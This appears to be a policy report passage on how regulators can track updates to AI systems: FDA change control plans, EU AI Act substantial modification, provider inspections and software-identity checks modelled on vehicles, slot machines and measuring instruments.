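The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes. It compares the unmodified device with the device after each individual change, then considers how the changes might affect one another and what their combined effect would be. The FDA also suggests a table that links every planned change to its test methods, so that a reviewer can spot any change that has no test.

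Some changes cannot go into a plan. The device must keep its intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to the older product it was compared with. The FDA also says most changes to the indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients the device is for, would be too hard to assess in advance. It will consider automatic updates, but advises manufacturers to set limits on them and discuss them with the agency early.

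One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided sensitivity stays within a stated margin of the original device. A retrained version that does this can go into service without new approval. In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts. Although this is an improvement, the manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise it, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

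If a manufacturer wants to make a change outside the plan, it uses the ordinary questions to decide whether the change needs a new submission. If the change is in the plan but the manufacturer makes it in a different way, it will probably need a new submission. The FDA's example is ventilator software whose maker has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the correct answer) from the one in the protocol. Changing the plan itself will generally require a submission too. Departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the agency can then seize it or seek a court order.

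### How manufacturers have used the plans

Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026) reports the findings in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Of 794 devices, 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan. Of these plans, 90% included a list of changes, 83% a protocol, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. Of the notification plans, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, and only 30% on contacting users directly.

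These percentages cover only what the researchers could find in public, so a missing impact assessment may exist in the confidential submission. But a hospital that cannot see the list of permitted changes cannot tell whether a difference it notices is one of them. Dabek and colleagues concluded that unidentified barriers were holding manufacturers back, since companies with varying amounts of experience had obtained authorisation.

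An update to IMVARIA's Fibresolve shows how much a plan can allow. Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The authorised version used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network of a different design, which also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air the patient can breathe out. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the 300 patients from the original study, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. Neither gain was statistically significant.

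The plan required version 2 to be no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. That margin is wide for software that detected 41% of cases, because version 2 could have passed with a true sensitivity just above 31%. The plan also held version 2 to the original device's minimums of 30% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity. Some of the study's authors work for IMVARIA, and testing both versions on the same patients gives little evidence of how either would perform elsewhere. The test does show whether the update made the device much worse than the one the FDA authorised.

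For 29 of the 300 patients, nobody had recorded the lung measurement, so the software used version 1 instead. The updated product therefore contains both models and a rule for choosing between them, and its release record has to include all three.

### Small losses that add up

The FDA recommends comparing each modified device with both the original device and the last modified version, because small losses can add up across updates. Suppose a regulator approves a diagnostic model at 92% sensitivity and lets it lose up to one percentage point per update. If the provider releases five updates and each loses exactly one point, every update is within the limit, but sensitivity falls to 87%.

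| Version | Sensitivity | Change from the previous version | Change from the approved version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 92% | | |
| Update 1 | 91% | −1: pass | −1: pass |
| Update 2 | 90% | −1: pass | −2: fail |
| Update 3 | 89% | −1: pass | −3: fail |
| Update 4 | 88% | −1: pass | −4: fail |
| Update 5 | 87% | −1: pass | −5: fail |

If the provider compares each update only with its predecessor, all five pass and the model's sensitivity falls to 87%. The model then misses 130 of every 1,000 patients with the disease, compared with 80 for the approved version. If the provider instead compared each update with the approved version, update 2 would fail.

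Comparing an update only with the approved version can also miss a drop in performance. If one update raises sensitivity to 96% and the next lowers it to 92%, the model is no worse than when the regulator approved it. But doctors who had become used to the better version would see missed cases double, from 40 to 80 per 1,000. Comparing each update with both the approved version and the previous one catches this drop as well as the slow decline.

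The FDA applies the same logic between products. A company seeking to market a similar device must compare it with the older device as authorised, without any changes made under that device's PCCP. However, once the FDA has cleared a later submission that includes those changes, companies can use the modified device for comparison. The starting point can therefore move with each new clearance, and a series of clearances could allow the slow decline that the rule prevents within a single plan. A fixed minimum, such as 90% sensitivity in every version, would prevent that as well.

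The one-point limit is also harder to enforce than it looks in the table, because the provider can only estimate sensitivity. Suppose an update is exactly as sensitive as the approved version and the two disagree on 3% of patients with the disease. The provider would need test results from about 2,600 such patients to have a 90% chance of showing, at the usual 5% error level, that the update has lost less than one point of sensitivity. The Fibresolve study had 83, and its 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. A regulator that sets a tight limit must therefore also require a large test set, or harmless updates will often fail.

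### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also treats planned changes differently from unplanned ones. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in service, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

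Suppose the provider of the referral model retrains it every three months on recent letters. If the initial assessment covered this retraining and its expected effects, the provider can keep retraining without a new assessment, though the system must still meet every requirement. If the provider had not planned the retraining, it would have to check whether the new version still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Using the model to rank job applicants would change its intended purpose and so require a new assessment, however well it performed.

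*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan has to be. This could matter a great deal for the stand-alone high-risk systems that providers assess themselves. A provider might write that it will "improve the model periodically" and treat every later version as planned. The FDA can reject such wording, or authorise the device only after the manufacturer withdraws the plan. Under self-assessment, nobody outside the company reads the plan beforehand, so a dispute over it would probably begin after something had gone wrong. The Act instructs the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, which would be most useful if they set a minimum level of detail for planned changes.

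For medical AI in the EU, a planned change under the AI Act may still be a significant change under the Medical Device Regulation. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost of new assessments often leads manufacturers to sell devices whose models never change. The reform would add predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) to the device rules, bringing the two laws closer together.

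### Triggers for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no certificate to extend or renew, so its provider has to decide when to write a new report. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on such models, a model's life starts with the main training run and includes the provider's later work on it, so an updated model can remain the same model in EU law.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks providers of the most capable models to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks. Providers must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting those risks no longer holds. Examples include further training, new tools or more computing power that materially change what the model can do or tends to do. An update may also be needed after a material change in how people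 use the model, a serious incident, or evidence that earlier evaluations were unreliable. A provider making a deliberate change must finish the assessment and the report before release. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, the model has not changed. Each update needs a changelog, a version number and a date.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law does not define "substantially modified",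 but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

Neither trigger depends on the model's name. When OpenAI put a new model into ChatGPT as "GPT-5.6 Sol" in August 2026, keeping the old name would not have exempted it from either rule. But both triggers mainly cover severe risks. Anthropic made Claude Code worse by lowering its default effort and adding a prompt line to shorten its answers, and neither change would have given the company an obvious reason to update a report on catastrophic risk. A regulator that wants to know whether a service still works as well as the approved version needs a separate trigger for loss of quality.

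### Can a provider plan changes it cannot foresee?

All plans of this kind face the objection that a provider can only list the changes it expects. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* makes this point about innovative medical devices, and it applies more strongly to general-purpose models. In early 2025 a provider might have planned to retrain its chatbot, but could hardly have described the training methods, tools and reasoning settings it would use a year later. A device maker that builds on somebody else's model finds it even harder to predict changes, because the model's developer may not disclose its plans.

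A regulator could respond by limiting how far measured performance may shift, whatever causes the shift. For the referral model, the plan might allow any change to the weights, prompt or serving software if the new version stays within one percentage point of the approved version at finding urgent cases, and loses no more than two points in any of several patient groups. The provider would have to run the test before every release. It would still need a new approval to add a function that the test does not measure, such as recommending treatment.

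On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, inviting comments until 19 October (FDA, 2026). The paper poses 26 questions and is not guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the FDA's paper suggests that manufacturers could repeat benchmark tests on modified devices. It also raises the idea of a master file, in which a model's developer would give the FDA information that device makers could rely on. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

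Limits on behaviour answer much of the objection for a product with one job, because the regulator can define good performance and collect enough cases to measure it. Even then, a harmless update can fail by chance. If the plan sets 20 separate limits and the update has a 90% chance of passing each, it has only a 12% chance of passing all of them when the results are independent. The chance is higher if the results are correlated, but the provider would still need much larger test sets than for a single limit. Repeated testing also makes a test less reliable. A provider that tries 50 candidate versions on the same 2,000 letters will tend to pick the one that happens to suit those letters, even if no developer reads them. The FDA's PCCP guidance asks manufacturers how they will prevent this, and a regulator could help by withholding some of the letters from the provider.

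Providers often use a second language model to judge a language model's free-text answers. If the provider has also updated the judge, a better score may not mean a better product. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* notes that the FDA's PCCP guidance sets no standards for such judges, and proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any change that a judge selected. It acknowledges that much of the evidence on judges comes from preprints and that its own proposals need testing. In the meantime, it would be prudent to use the same, unchanged judge for every comparison and have clinicians check a sample of its grades.

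The reply is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot. People use it for thousands of purposes, so any list of tests will leave out something that matters to somebody, and an update could pass every test while giving worse legal advice in Portuguese. Minimum scores are also not enough, because some abilities are dangerous. A new version that gives much better instructions for making a pathogen has to fail, so the regulator would need maximum scores too. A regulator can reasonably set limits on a few serious harms and a few important uses. Its approval would then cover the model's behaviour in those areas, and the provider could change the rest without new approval.

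## Inspecting the producer and its update process

The rules for sorting updates rely heavily on the provider to notice that a change matters, test it properly and tell the regulator. A regulator can visit the provider to check that it does. Vehicle authorities have long made such checks, which they call conformity of production. They cannot test every car that leaves a factory, so they examine the production process and then test a sample of the cars.

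An inspector can sample a hosted model even though it has no production line. Past updates are the obvious samples, because each one creates a new version. Servers are also worth sampling, because a routing fault at Anthropic in 2025 sent requests to the wrong ones.

### Checks on car production

The European Union sets out the procedure in Article 31 and Annex IV of Regulation 2018/858. Before granting an approval, the authority must verify that the manufacturer has adequate procedures for building vehicles that match the type. It can make this initial assessment itself, appoint another body or rely on another member state's approval authority. It may also accept a certificate under ISO 9001, a general quality management standard, if the certificate covers the product and the manufacturer has not recently lost an approval through poor control of production. The manufacturer must also agree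 a written control plan with the authority, listing the tests it will run on its output and how often. If a sample fails, the manufacturer must test more samples and correct the process.

After approval, the authority must check or test samples taken at the manufacturer's premises at least once every three years, unless the rules for that particular system set a different frequency. It must choose test values at random within any permitted range, and it keeps its access to the software and algorithms. Inspectors can also audit the manufacturer's controls at any time, including by entering its factories, laboratories and warehouses.

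Even so, the authority relies on the manufacturer in several ways. Inspectors may run the tests in the manufacturer's own laboratory, and may base the minimum number of samples on the results of the manufacturer's own checks. If they find the controls unsatisfactory, they must send samples to a technical service. For some subjects, such as horns, windscreen wipers and electromagnetic compatibility, but not braking or steering, the authority can designate a department of the manufacturer as the technical service for the approval tests.

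### Certifying how a manufacturer updates its cars

These checks were designed for factories, and a car maker can change the software long after the car has left one. Annex IV therefore also requires manufacturers to comply with UN Regulation No. 156. Under the original version of that regulation, reproduced in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, the manufacturer needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning the procedures by which it prepares, checks and sends out updates. It must show the approval authority or a technical service that it can, among other things:

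- identify every version of the software in an approved system, with its hash
- verify that the software on a component matches the RXSWIN
- find other systems that depend on the one it is updating
- identify the vehicles that will receive the update and check that it is compatible with their last known configuration
- assess whether the update affects an approved system, adds a function or makes earlier test results out of date
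- protect the update against tampering.

The manufacturer must also keep a record of each update, including the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, confirmation that it passed its tests, and whether the manufacturer sought approval for it. An inspector can use these records to follow an update from the first decision to its release.

The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that regulating these areas calls for a very different approach from conventional vehicle regulations. The manufacturer submits its management system for assessment, and the agency interviews the people involved. An April 2026 proposal to revise the guidance on Regulation No. 156, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, likewise has manufacturers demonstrate compliance through documents, a presentation and an audit. The authority also tests a vehicle of each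 type to check whether the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented.

The certificate lasts for up to three years. The authority may check compliance at any time and withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements. The manufacturer must report any change that affects the certificate's relevance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, certificates issued under the stricter 2025 amendments will name those amendments, because manufacturers may have to change their management systems to meet them.

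Paragraph 9.1.3 would be the most useful for an AI regulator to copy. It requires the authority or its technical service to review the manufacturer's decisions periodically, particularly where the manufacturer chose not to report an update. In the steering example, build 4.1 repaired the code that logs faults, and the manufacturer did not report the change. An inspector could select that build, read the manufacturer's reasoning and ask for evidence that the repair had no effect on steering. The authority may review only a sample of updates in this way.

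The certificate has limited effect once cars are on the market. A manufacturer needs it to apply for a new approval under the regulation, but existing approvals remain valid if the certificate expires.

### FDA inspections since February 2026

The FDA inspects device manufacturers under a quality rule that took effect on 2 February 2026 and incorporates ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices. The FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026) tells inspectors to start from the risks to patients, using complaints, injury reports and recalls. It divides the quality system into six areas, including change control. The FDA (2026) explained at a public briefing in April that every inspection now covers all six areas to some extent.

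A routine inspection may cover little of the update process. *FDA's Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (Masley-Joseph, 2026) describes two inspection models. Under the model for routine repeat visits, the inspector must examine at least one element in each area. Change control has four elements: changes to the quality system, to software, to products and processes, and to purchasing. The ISO 13485 clauses listed under the software element concern programs the manufacturer uses in its quality system, production and measurements. An update to the device's own AI model comes under product and process changes instead, which an inspector must examine on a first surveillance visit but may skip on later ones. The inspector could therefore meet the minimum for change control by reviewing a new supplier, without examining any model update. The design area also has an element on changes,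 but the inspector could choose any of the other eleven elements in that area instead.

US law used to require the FDA to inspect certain domestic manufacturers every two years, but in 2017 Congress replaced that rule with a schedule based on risk. In 2008 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had found that the FDA was missing the two-year target. FDAnews' *FDA Not Meeting Device Inspection Requirements* gives the actual intervals at the time as three years for higher-risk sites and five for medium-risk ones. For foreign sites, the FDA estimated six and 27 years respectively.

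Recent figures allow only a rough estimate of how often the FDA inspects device makers. The FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* lists 29,178 registered device establishments for the 2025 fiscal year. The agency made 3,732 routine and for-cause inspections that year, but this total includes drug sites. *FDA inspections in 2025*, by the law firm Reed Smith, puts device inspections at about 2,330, up from 2,150 the year before. That is about one inspection for every 12.5 establishments. Reed Smith must be counting some visits that the FDA's total excludes, because its drug and device figures add up to more than 3,732. Inspection frequency also depends on risk. The FDA does not routinely inspect makers of the lowest-risk devices, but it normally visits makers of the riskiest ones eight to twelve months after approval.

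Inspections started slowly under the new rule. An FDA official said on 6 May that the agency had made "just north of 100" of them, according to the regulatory affairs society RAPS's *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* (2026). At its 2025 pace, the agency would have made nearly 600 in that time, if both figures count the same kinds of inspection.

The FDA can also demand records remotely, before a visit or in place of one. This suits software because an inspector checking an update process spends much of the time reading records. The new rule also lets inspectors read a company's internal audits, which used to be confidential. Inspectors may learn more about known problems, but staff may write audits less frankly if they expect the FDA to read them.

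More frequent visits would not solve everything. GAO's *Medical Technology* reported in 1992 that FDA device inspections had often missed problems that emerged later.

### Annual and unannounced audits in the EU

EU notified bodies visit device manufacturers more regularly. Under the Medical Device Regulation, they carry out a surveillance audit of each manufacturer with a certified quality system at least once every 12 months. At least once every five years, they must also make an unannounced visit to the manufacturer's site or, where appropriate, a supplier's, where they normally test a sample of devices and compare them with the technical file.

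The fraud at the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows why unannounced inspections matter. PIP held an EU certificate but filled many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced every one. In that time it never inspected PIP's business records or had implants examined. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the law then in force did not generally require notified bodies to make unannounced visits or test devices, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply.

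An AI provider could mislead an inspector more easily than PIP did, by demonstrating the approved version on one server while customers used a different version on another. A surprise visit would help only if the inspector chose which servers to examine and saw live records from the service.

### Pre-Cert: approving the developer

If a developer's process is good enough, a regulator might approve the developer and spend less time on each product. The FDA explored this idea in its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot from 2017 to 2022. It chose nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Roche, Samsung and Google's sister company Verily. It planned to appraise each developer on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a culture of dealing with problems early. A precertified company could then release lower-risk software with a shorter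 review or none, provided it monitored how the software performed in use.

US device law was an obstacle to precertifying companies because it ties authorisation to a product. To test precertification under existing law, the FDA used De Novo classification, the route for new kinds of device that pose low or moderate risk. But a De Novo decision creates a category that other manufacturers can use, so the agency could not reserve the lighter treatment for companies it had precertified. In its final report in September 2022, the FDA concluded that such an approach would require legislation. Three months later, Congress instead authorised predetermined change control plans, each of which applies to a single device.

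The pilot therefore did not settle whether products from well-run developers can safely get less review. The Claude Code bug at Anthropic is a reason for caution, since a precertified developer might have had the same safeguards that failed to catch it.

### What to examine at an AI provider

An inspector visiting an AI provider should first ask for the deployment logs, which record what went live, when and on which servers. The serving software should produce these logs automatically. The inspector then picks deployments from the logs and looks for the approval for each one.

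An inspector should sample from the changes that were deployed, not from the provider's list of approved changes, because a change that bypassed approval would not be on that list. According to xAI, the May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt bypassed code review. A sample of deployments could have included that edit, and the inspector would then have found that it had no matching review.

| Record | What the inspector checks | What it would have shown in an earlier case |
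| --- | --- | --- |
| Release permissions | Who can change the weights, prompt, filters and routing, and whether one person can do it alone | One employee could change Grok's prompt in February 2025 |
| Change log | Whether each deployment has an author, an approver, a reason and a decision about notifying the regulator | Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort to reduce waiting times |
| Deployment records | Whether every server received the approved build, and whether staff test the same build as the public | Many Anthropic employees were not running the public build of Claude Code |
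| Tests before release | Whether the provider fixed the tests and pass marks in advance and kept the results of rejected versions | Weeks of tests found no loss from the 100-word prompt line |

An inspector can tell from good records that the provider followed its procedure, but the procedure may still have been inadequate. In the last row's case, an inspector would have found Anthropic's testing of the prompt line in good order, yet a broader set of evaluations later revealed a 3% drop.

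Besides checking the paperwork for the hospital model that reads referral letters, the inspector could ask an employee without release rights to try editing the prompt on a test copy, to see whether the software blocks the change. The inspector could also choose a past update and have the provider load the stored version and repeat the reference tests. If the new scores differ from the recorded ones by more than random variation explains, either the recorded scores are wrong or the provider stored a different version.

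Private audits already check some parts of a producer and its update process. Many cloud and AI companies commission SOC 2 audits, in which an accounting firm examines security controls and may check whether a sample of software changes was properly approved. In January 2025 Anthropic announced its certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. The company's routing and compiler faults appeared seven months later. Auditors under that standard assess how a company manages AI risks in general, so they would have had no particular reason to examine the compiler.

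*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, calls for outside auditors to have secure access to confidential information at the leading AI companies. It grades audits by how much assurance they give, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that can withstand deception by the company. A service that changes every two weeks needs an audit near the upper end of this scale, because a time-limited audit gives little assurance about versions released after it ends.

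### Access under the EU AI Act

Once the high-risk duties take effect, the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system that includes procedures for managing modifications and for testing before, during and after development. A notified body that certifies this quality management system under the Act must audit it periodically and may enter the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests the AI. The Act does not set an interval for these audits. No outside body will routinely audit the stand-alone AI systems that providers assess themselves.

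National market surveillance authorities will be able to demand a provider's documentation and its training and test data. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. A deployment log should be much easier to get, since it reveals little about how the model works.

The European Commission has had enforcement powers for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it request documents and information from the provider. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, either to investigate systemic risks or when the information it has requested is insufficient to judge compliance. It can access the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Neither article provides for routine visits.

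The Commission can test today's model through an API, but this does not reveal what the provider changed last month. To find that out, it would have to request the change log and deployment records under Article 91. Because these models have no approved version, it could compare the records only with what the provider had told it, for instance in its technical documentation or risk report.

### Auditors hired by the companies they audit

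The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, relies on auditors that the companies hire themselves. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The audits could help with silent updates if the standards require complete deployment records and let the auditor choose which changes to examine.

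An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues measured this effect in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For a random group of plants, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the legal limit. The plants then reduced their pollution.

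The experiment made three changes at once, so the result does not show which mattered most. The quality of an update process is also harder to re-measure than pollution. But a regulator could copy all three changes by assigning auditors to AI providers, paying the auditors from a levy on the industry and sending a second auditor to re-examine some of the same updates.

Vehicle and device regulation only partly avoids the problem. Car makers pay the fees for EU type approval and can choose which member state's authority to apply to. Device manufacturers choose and pay their notified body, but FDA inspectors are government employees whom the manufacturer cannot replace.

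### What happens between visits

Even an independent and thorough inspector will struggle if visits are rare. A provider that releases an update every two weeks will release 78 updates between visits three years apart.

| Inspection | Longest normal interval | Updates in that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU vehicle production, where no other frequency applies | 3 years | 78 |
| Vehicle software update certificate | 3 years | 78 |
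| EU notified body, surveillance audit | 1 year | 26 |
| EU notified body, unannounced audit | 5 years | 130 |
| FDA device inspection | None set; 12.5 years on the rough 2025 average | 325 |

Suppose the provider of the referral model wrongly treated three of its 78 updates as harmless and did not report them. An inspector who examines ten updates at random has a 34% chance of picking at least one of the three. A 95% chance would require examining 49. Choosing updates by risk would improve the odds, but the provider's descriptions are a poor guide to risk if the provider has misjudged the updates.

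The delay is as serious as the sampling problem. With visits every three years, the average update has been out for 18 months by the time an inspector arrives. All three changes that made Claude Code worse in 2026 were gone within seven weeks of the first change, so an inspector arriving later would have found a working product and a record of the fault. That record would help the inspector judge the company's procedures, but the inspection would not have protected the people who used the faulty version.

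## Checking which software is running

Inspection visits are rare, and even then the inspector relies on the provider's records of which software was deployed. A regulator can also have the running system identify its software. Inspectors already do this with cars, slot machines and measuring instruments such as petrol pumps, which they can examine on the spot.

| Product | Who checks | With what | How often | Result of a mismatch |
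| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car in the EU | Roadworthiness inspectors or market surveillance authorities, if they choose to | A reader plugged into the diagnostic port | Periodic inspections start after four years at the latest, then follow at least every two | Depends on national rules |
| Slot machine in Nevada | The machine itself, and the regulator's agents | A built-in hash check, which an agent can also start from a laptop | At every restart, reset or opening of the door, and on demand | The machine stops taking bets |
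| Gambling server in Nevada | The server itself, and the regulator's agents | A built-in hash check | At least every 24 hours, and on demand | The server must block the program and display an alert |
| Petrol pump in Germany | A verification officer | The pump's display and the approval certificate | Every two years | The pump gets no new verification mark |

### Cars

Under the original UN Regulation No. 156, reproduced by Glama, an inspector must be able to read a car's RXSWIN in a standardised way, at least through the diagnostic port that garages use. If the manufacturer does not store the RXSWIN on the car, the inspector must be able to read the software versions through that port instead. The manufacturer must protect the RXSWIN and the software versions against unauthorised changes, and explain to the authority in confidence how it does so. An EU annex of 2026, published by the Council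 of the EU, also requires manufacturers to allow two-way access to the car's data through the port, for inspection among other purposes.

Zastrow gives the example of a steering update. The approved car reports steering number 0023. The authority approves the new software as an extension of the same certificate, with number 0024, and the manufacturer notifies the authorities that cars already on the road may have it. An inspector can read 0024 from the port at the next periodic inspection and confirm that it is authorised. A car that still reports 0023 may also be acceptable, because its owner may not have installed the update.

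The regulation enables inspectors to make this check but does not require them to. The check covers only the software's label, a number that the car's own software reports and that several builds can share. It also comes late, because a new car in the EU can go four years before its first periodic inspection.

### Slot machines

Gambling regulators check the installed files directly. *GAT* (Toms, 2023), a white paper from the testing company Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), reports that slot machines became computers in the 1980s and that criminals learned to alter the software without the manufacturer, casino or regulator noticing. Today a laboratory tests the software and records its hash, which the industry calls a signature. An inspector on the casino floor can then check that the installed software has the same signature.

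Inspectors traditionally switch the gambling machine off, take out the storage medium and test it on separate equipment, which is slow and can damage the medium. With the newer method, the Game Authentication Terminal (GAT) standard, the inspector connects a laptop by cable and instructs the machine to compute its own signatures. The calculation takes time, so the inspector can start it on a whole row of machines and return for the results. Toms suggests checking new machines, machines that have moved, machines that have just paid a jackpot, and others at random. An AI regulator could likewise check a server's software after a serious incident, when a mismatch would matter most.

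Some regulators question whether a machine can safely test itself. Toms replies that an outside party verified the signature-computing software before installation. This only partly answers the concern, because a field check is meant to find changes made since installation. Toms also recommends checking software externally when it leaves service, and describes GAT as a complement to traditional verification, not a replacement. GLI sells equipment for both methods.

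The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) require a machine to check itself by hashing its programs and data before play resumes, and to support GAT so that an agent can repeat the check on demand. Missouri's *Mo. Code Regs. tit. 11 § 45-5.192* requires the machine to return a result within 20 minutes, without the inspector having to open the locked compartment that holds the electronics. Maine's *16-633-20 Me. Code R. § 1* requires slot machines to meet GLI-11, a private standard (GLI, 2016) that provides for remote verification of the main control program where the machine supports it.

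Nevada still specifies SHA-1, an old hash function, for the on-demand check. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a new scheme for AI should use SHA-256 or something stronger.

Nevada's rules for games that run on a central server are the closest parallel to a hosted model. The server must check itself every 24 hours and keep the results for at least 90 days. It must also log every change to a control program, including who made it, when and why. Administrator access requires a second person to take part, which would have stopped a lone employee from editing Grok's prompt. Ontario's gambling regulator, AGCO, has a rule called *Self-Authentication of Gaming Software on the Server*, which requires that an independent device or independent software be able to authenticate all critical software on a slot machine server. AGCO's *Verification of Critical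 Game Software* requires every result to be recorded in a report that the regulator can read and nobody can alter.

A matching hash is not always enough, because the regulator may have withdrawn its approval of that build. Toms therefore advises regulators to keep a current database of the software on every machine. Nevada Revised Statutes *463.305* requires the state's regulator to keep a list of approved devices, and allows it to order a casino to remove a device whose approval it has suspended or revoked. The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) forbids casinos to alter how approved devices operate. It also allows the regulator to revoke approval if a device does not operate as approved, and the revocation stands while the manufacturer seeks a review.

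Nevada also has a behavioural check for machines whose games involve skill, which can reveal problems that leave every file unchanged. After every 10,000 games, the machine compares the share of bets it has paid back with the share it should pay in theory. If the two differ by more than 4% three times in a row, the machine stops.

The daily and automatic checks matter because there are few inspectors. According to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Board Informational Report* (2026), its auditors visit each large casino about once every two to three years, mainly to examine revenue and compliance with the rules.

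### Measuring instruments

Regulators of petrol pumps, scales and electricity meters have a similar problem, since a small change in software could overcharge thousands of customers. Document D 31 from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) sets out general software requirements. Guide 7.2 from WELMEC, the cooperation body for European metrology authorities, explains how to meet the EU's requirements.

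D 31 requires an identifier that is inextricably linked to the software it identifies. A checksum computed from the program meets this requirement far better than a version number in a separate settings file. The instrument must show the identifier on command, at start-up or during operation. The approval certificate gives the approved identifier and explains how to display the one on the instrument, so an officer at a petrol station can compare them without special equipment. If the manufacturer can update the instrument remotely, then under WELMEC's guide the instrument should also keep a record of each download. The officer can then see that the software changed between two visits, even if the current version is approved.

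Both documents let manufacturers separate the software that affects the measurement from the rest. For example, the maker of a petrol pump can change the advertisements on the pump's screen without touching the approved part of the software. Nevada similarly distinguishes control programs, which help decide who wins, from graphics or sounds used only for entertainment.

### Why a hosted model is harder to check

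The check has to cover all of a language model's weights, because an edit meant to improve the model's jokes may also change how it reads a referral letter. The provider can leave the colours of a web page out of the release record, but it cannot exempt some of the weights in the same way.

The larger difficulty is that the inspector never has possession of the machine. A hosted model may run on thousands of servers in several countries, some of them owned by a reseller, and the provider starts and stops servers as demand changes. An inspector who sends a request over the network cannot see which server answers. If the inspector asks for a version number, the provider's own software supplies it.

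Two servers may also differ legitimately, because providers often release an update to a few servers first and watch for problems before extending it to the rest. During that period the inspector should expect two builds, needs an approved record for each, and should treat a third build as a mismatch.

### How many servers to check

Suppose the provider of the referral model lets an inspector log in to any server and hash its files. Checking every server this way would be slow, so the inspector draws some at random. If a share *s* of a large fleet runs another build, the chance that *n* randomly drawn servers include at least one of them is

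1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 2% of servers run another build, each random draw has a 98% chance of missing them. The chance that 149 draws all miss them is 0.98<sup>149</sup>, or 4.9%, so the inspector has a 95% chance of finding at least one.

| Share of servers running another build | Servers to draw for a 95% chance of finding one |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

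Once a fleet is large, its size has little effect on how many servers the inspector needs to check. The inspector needs about 149 whether the provider has 10,000 servers or 100,000, and 138 if it has only 1,000. Detecting rarer deviations requires checking more servers. If all 149 servers match, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that less than 2% of the fleet runs something else. In a fleet of 10,000, that could still be nearly 200 servers.

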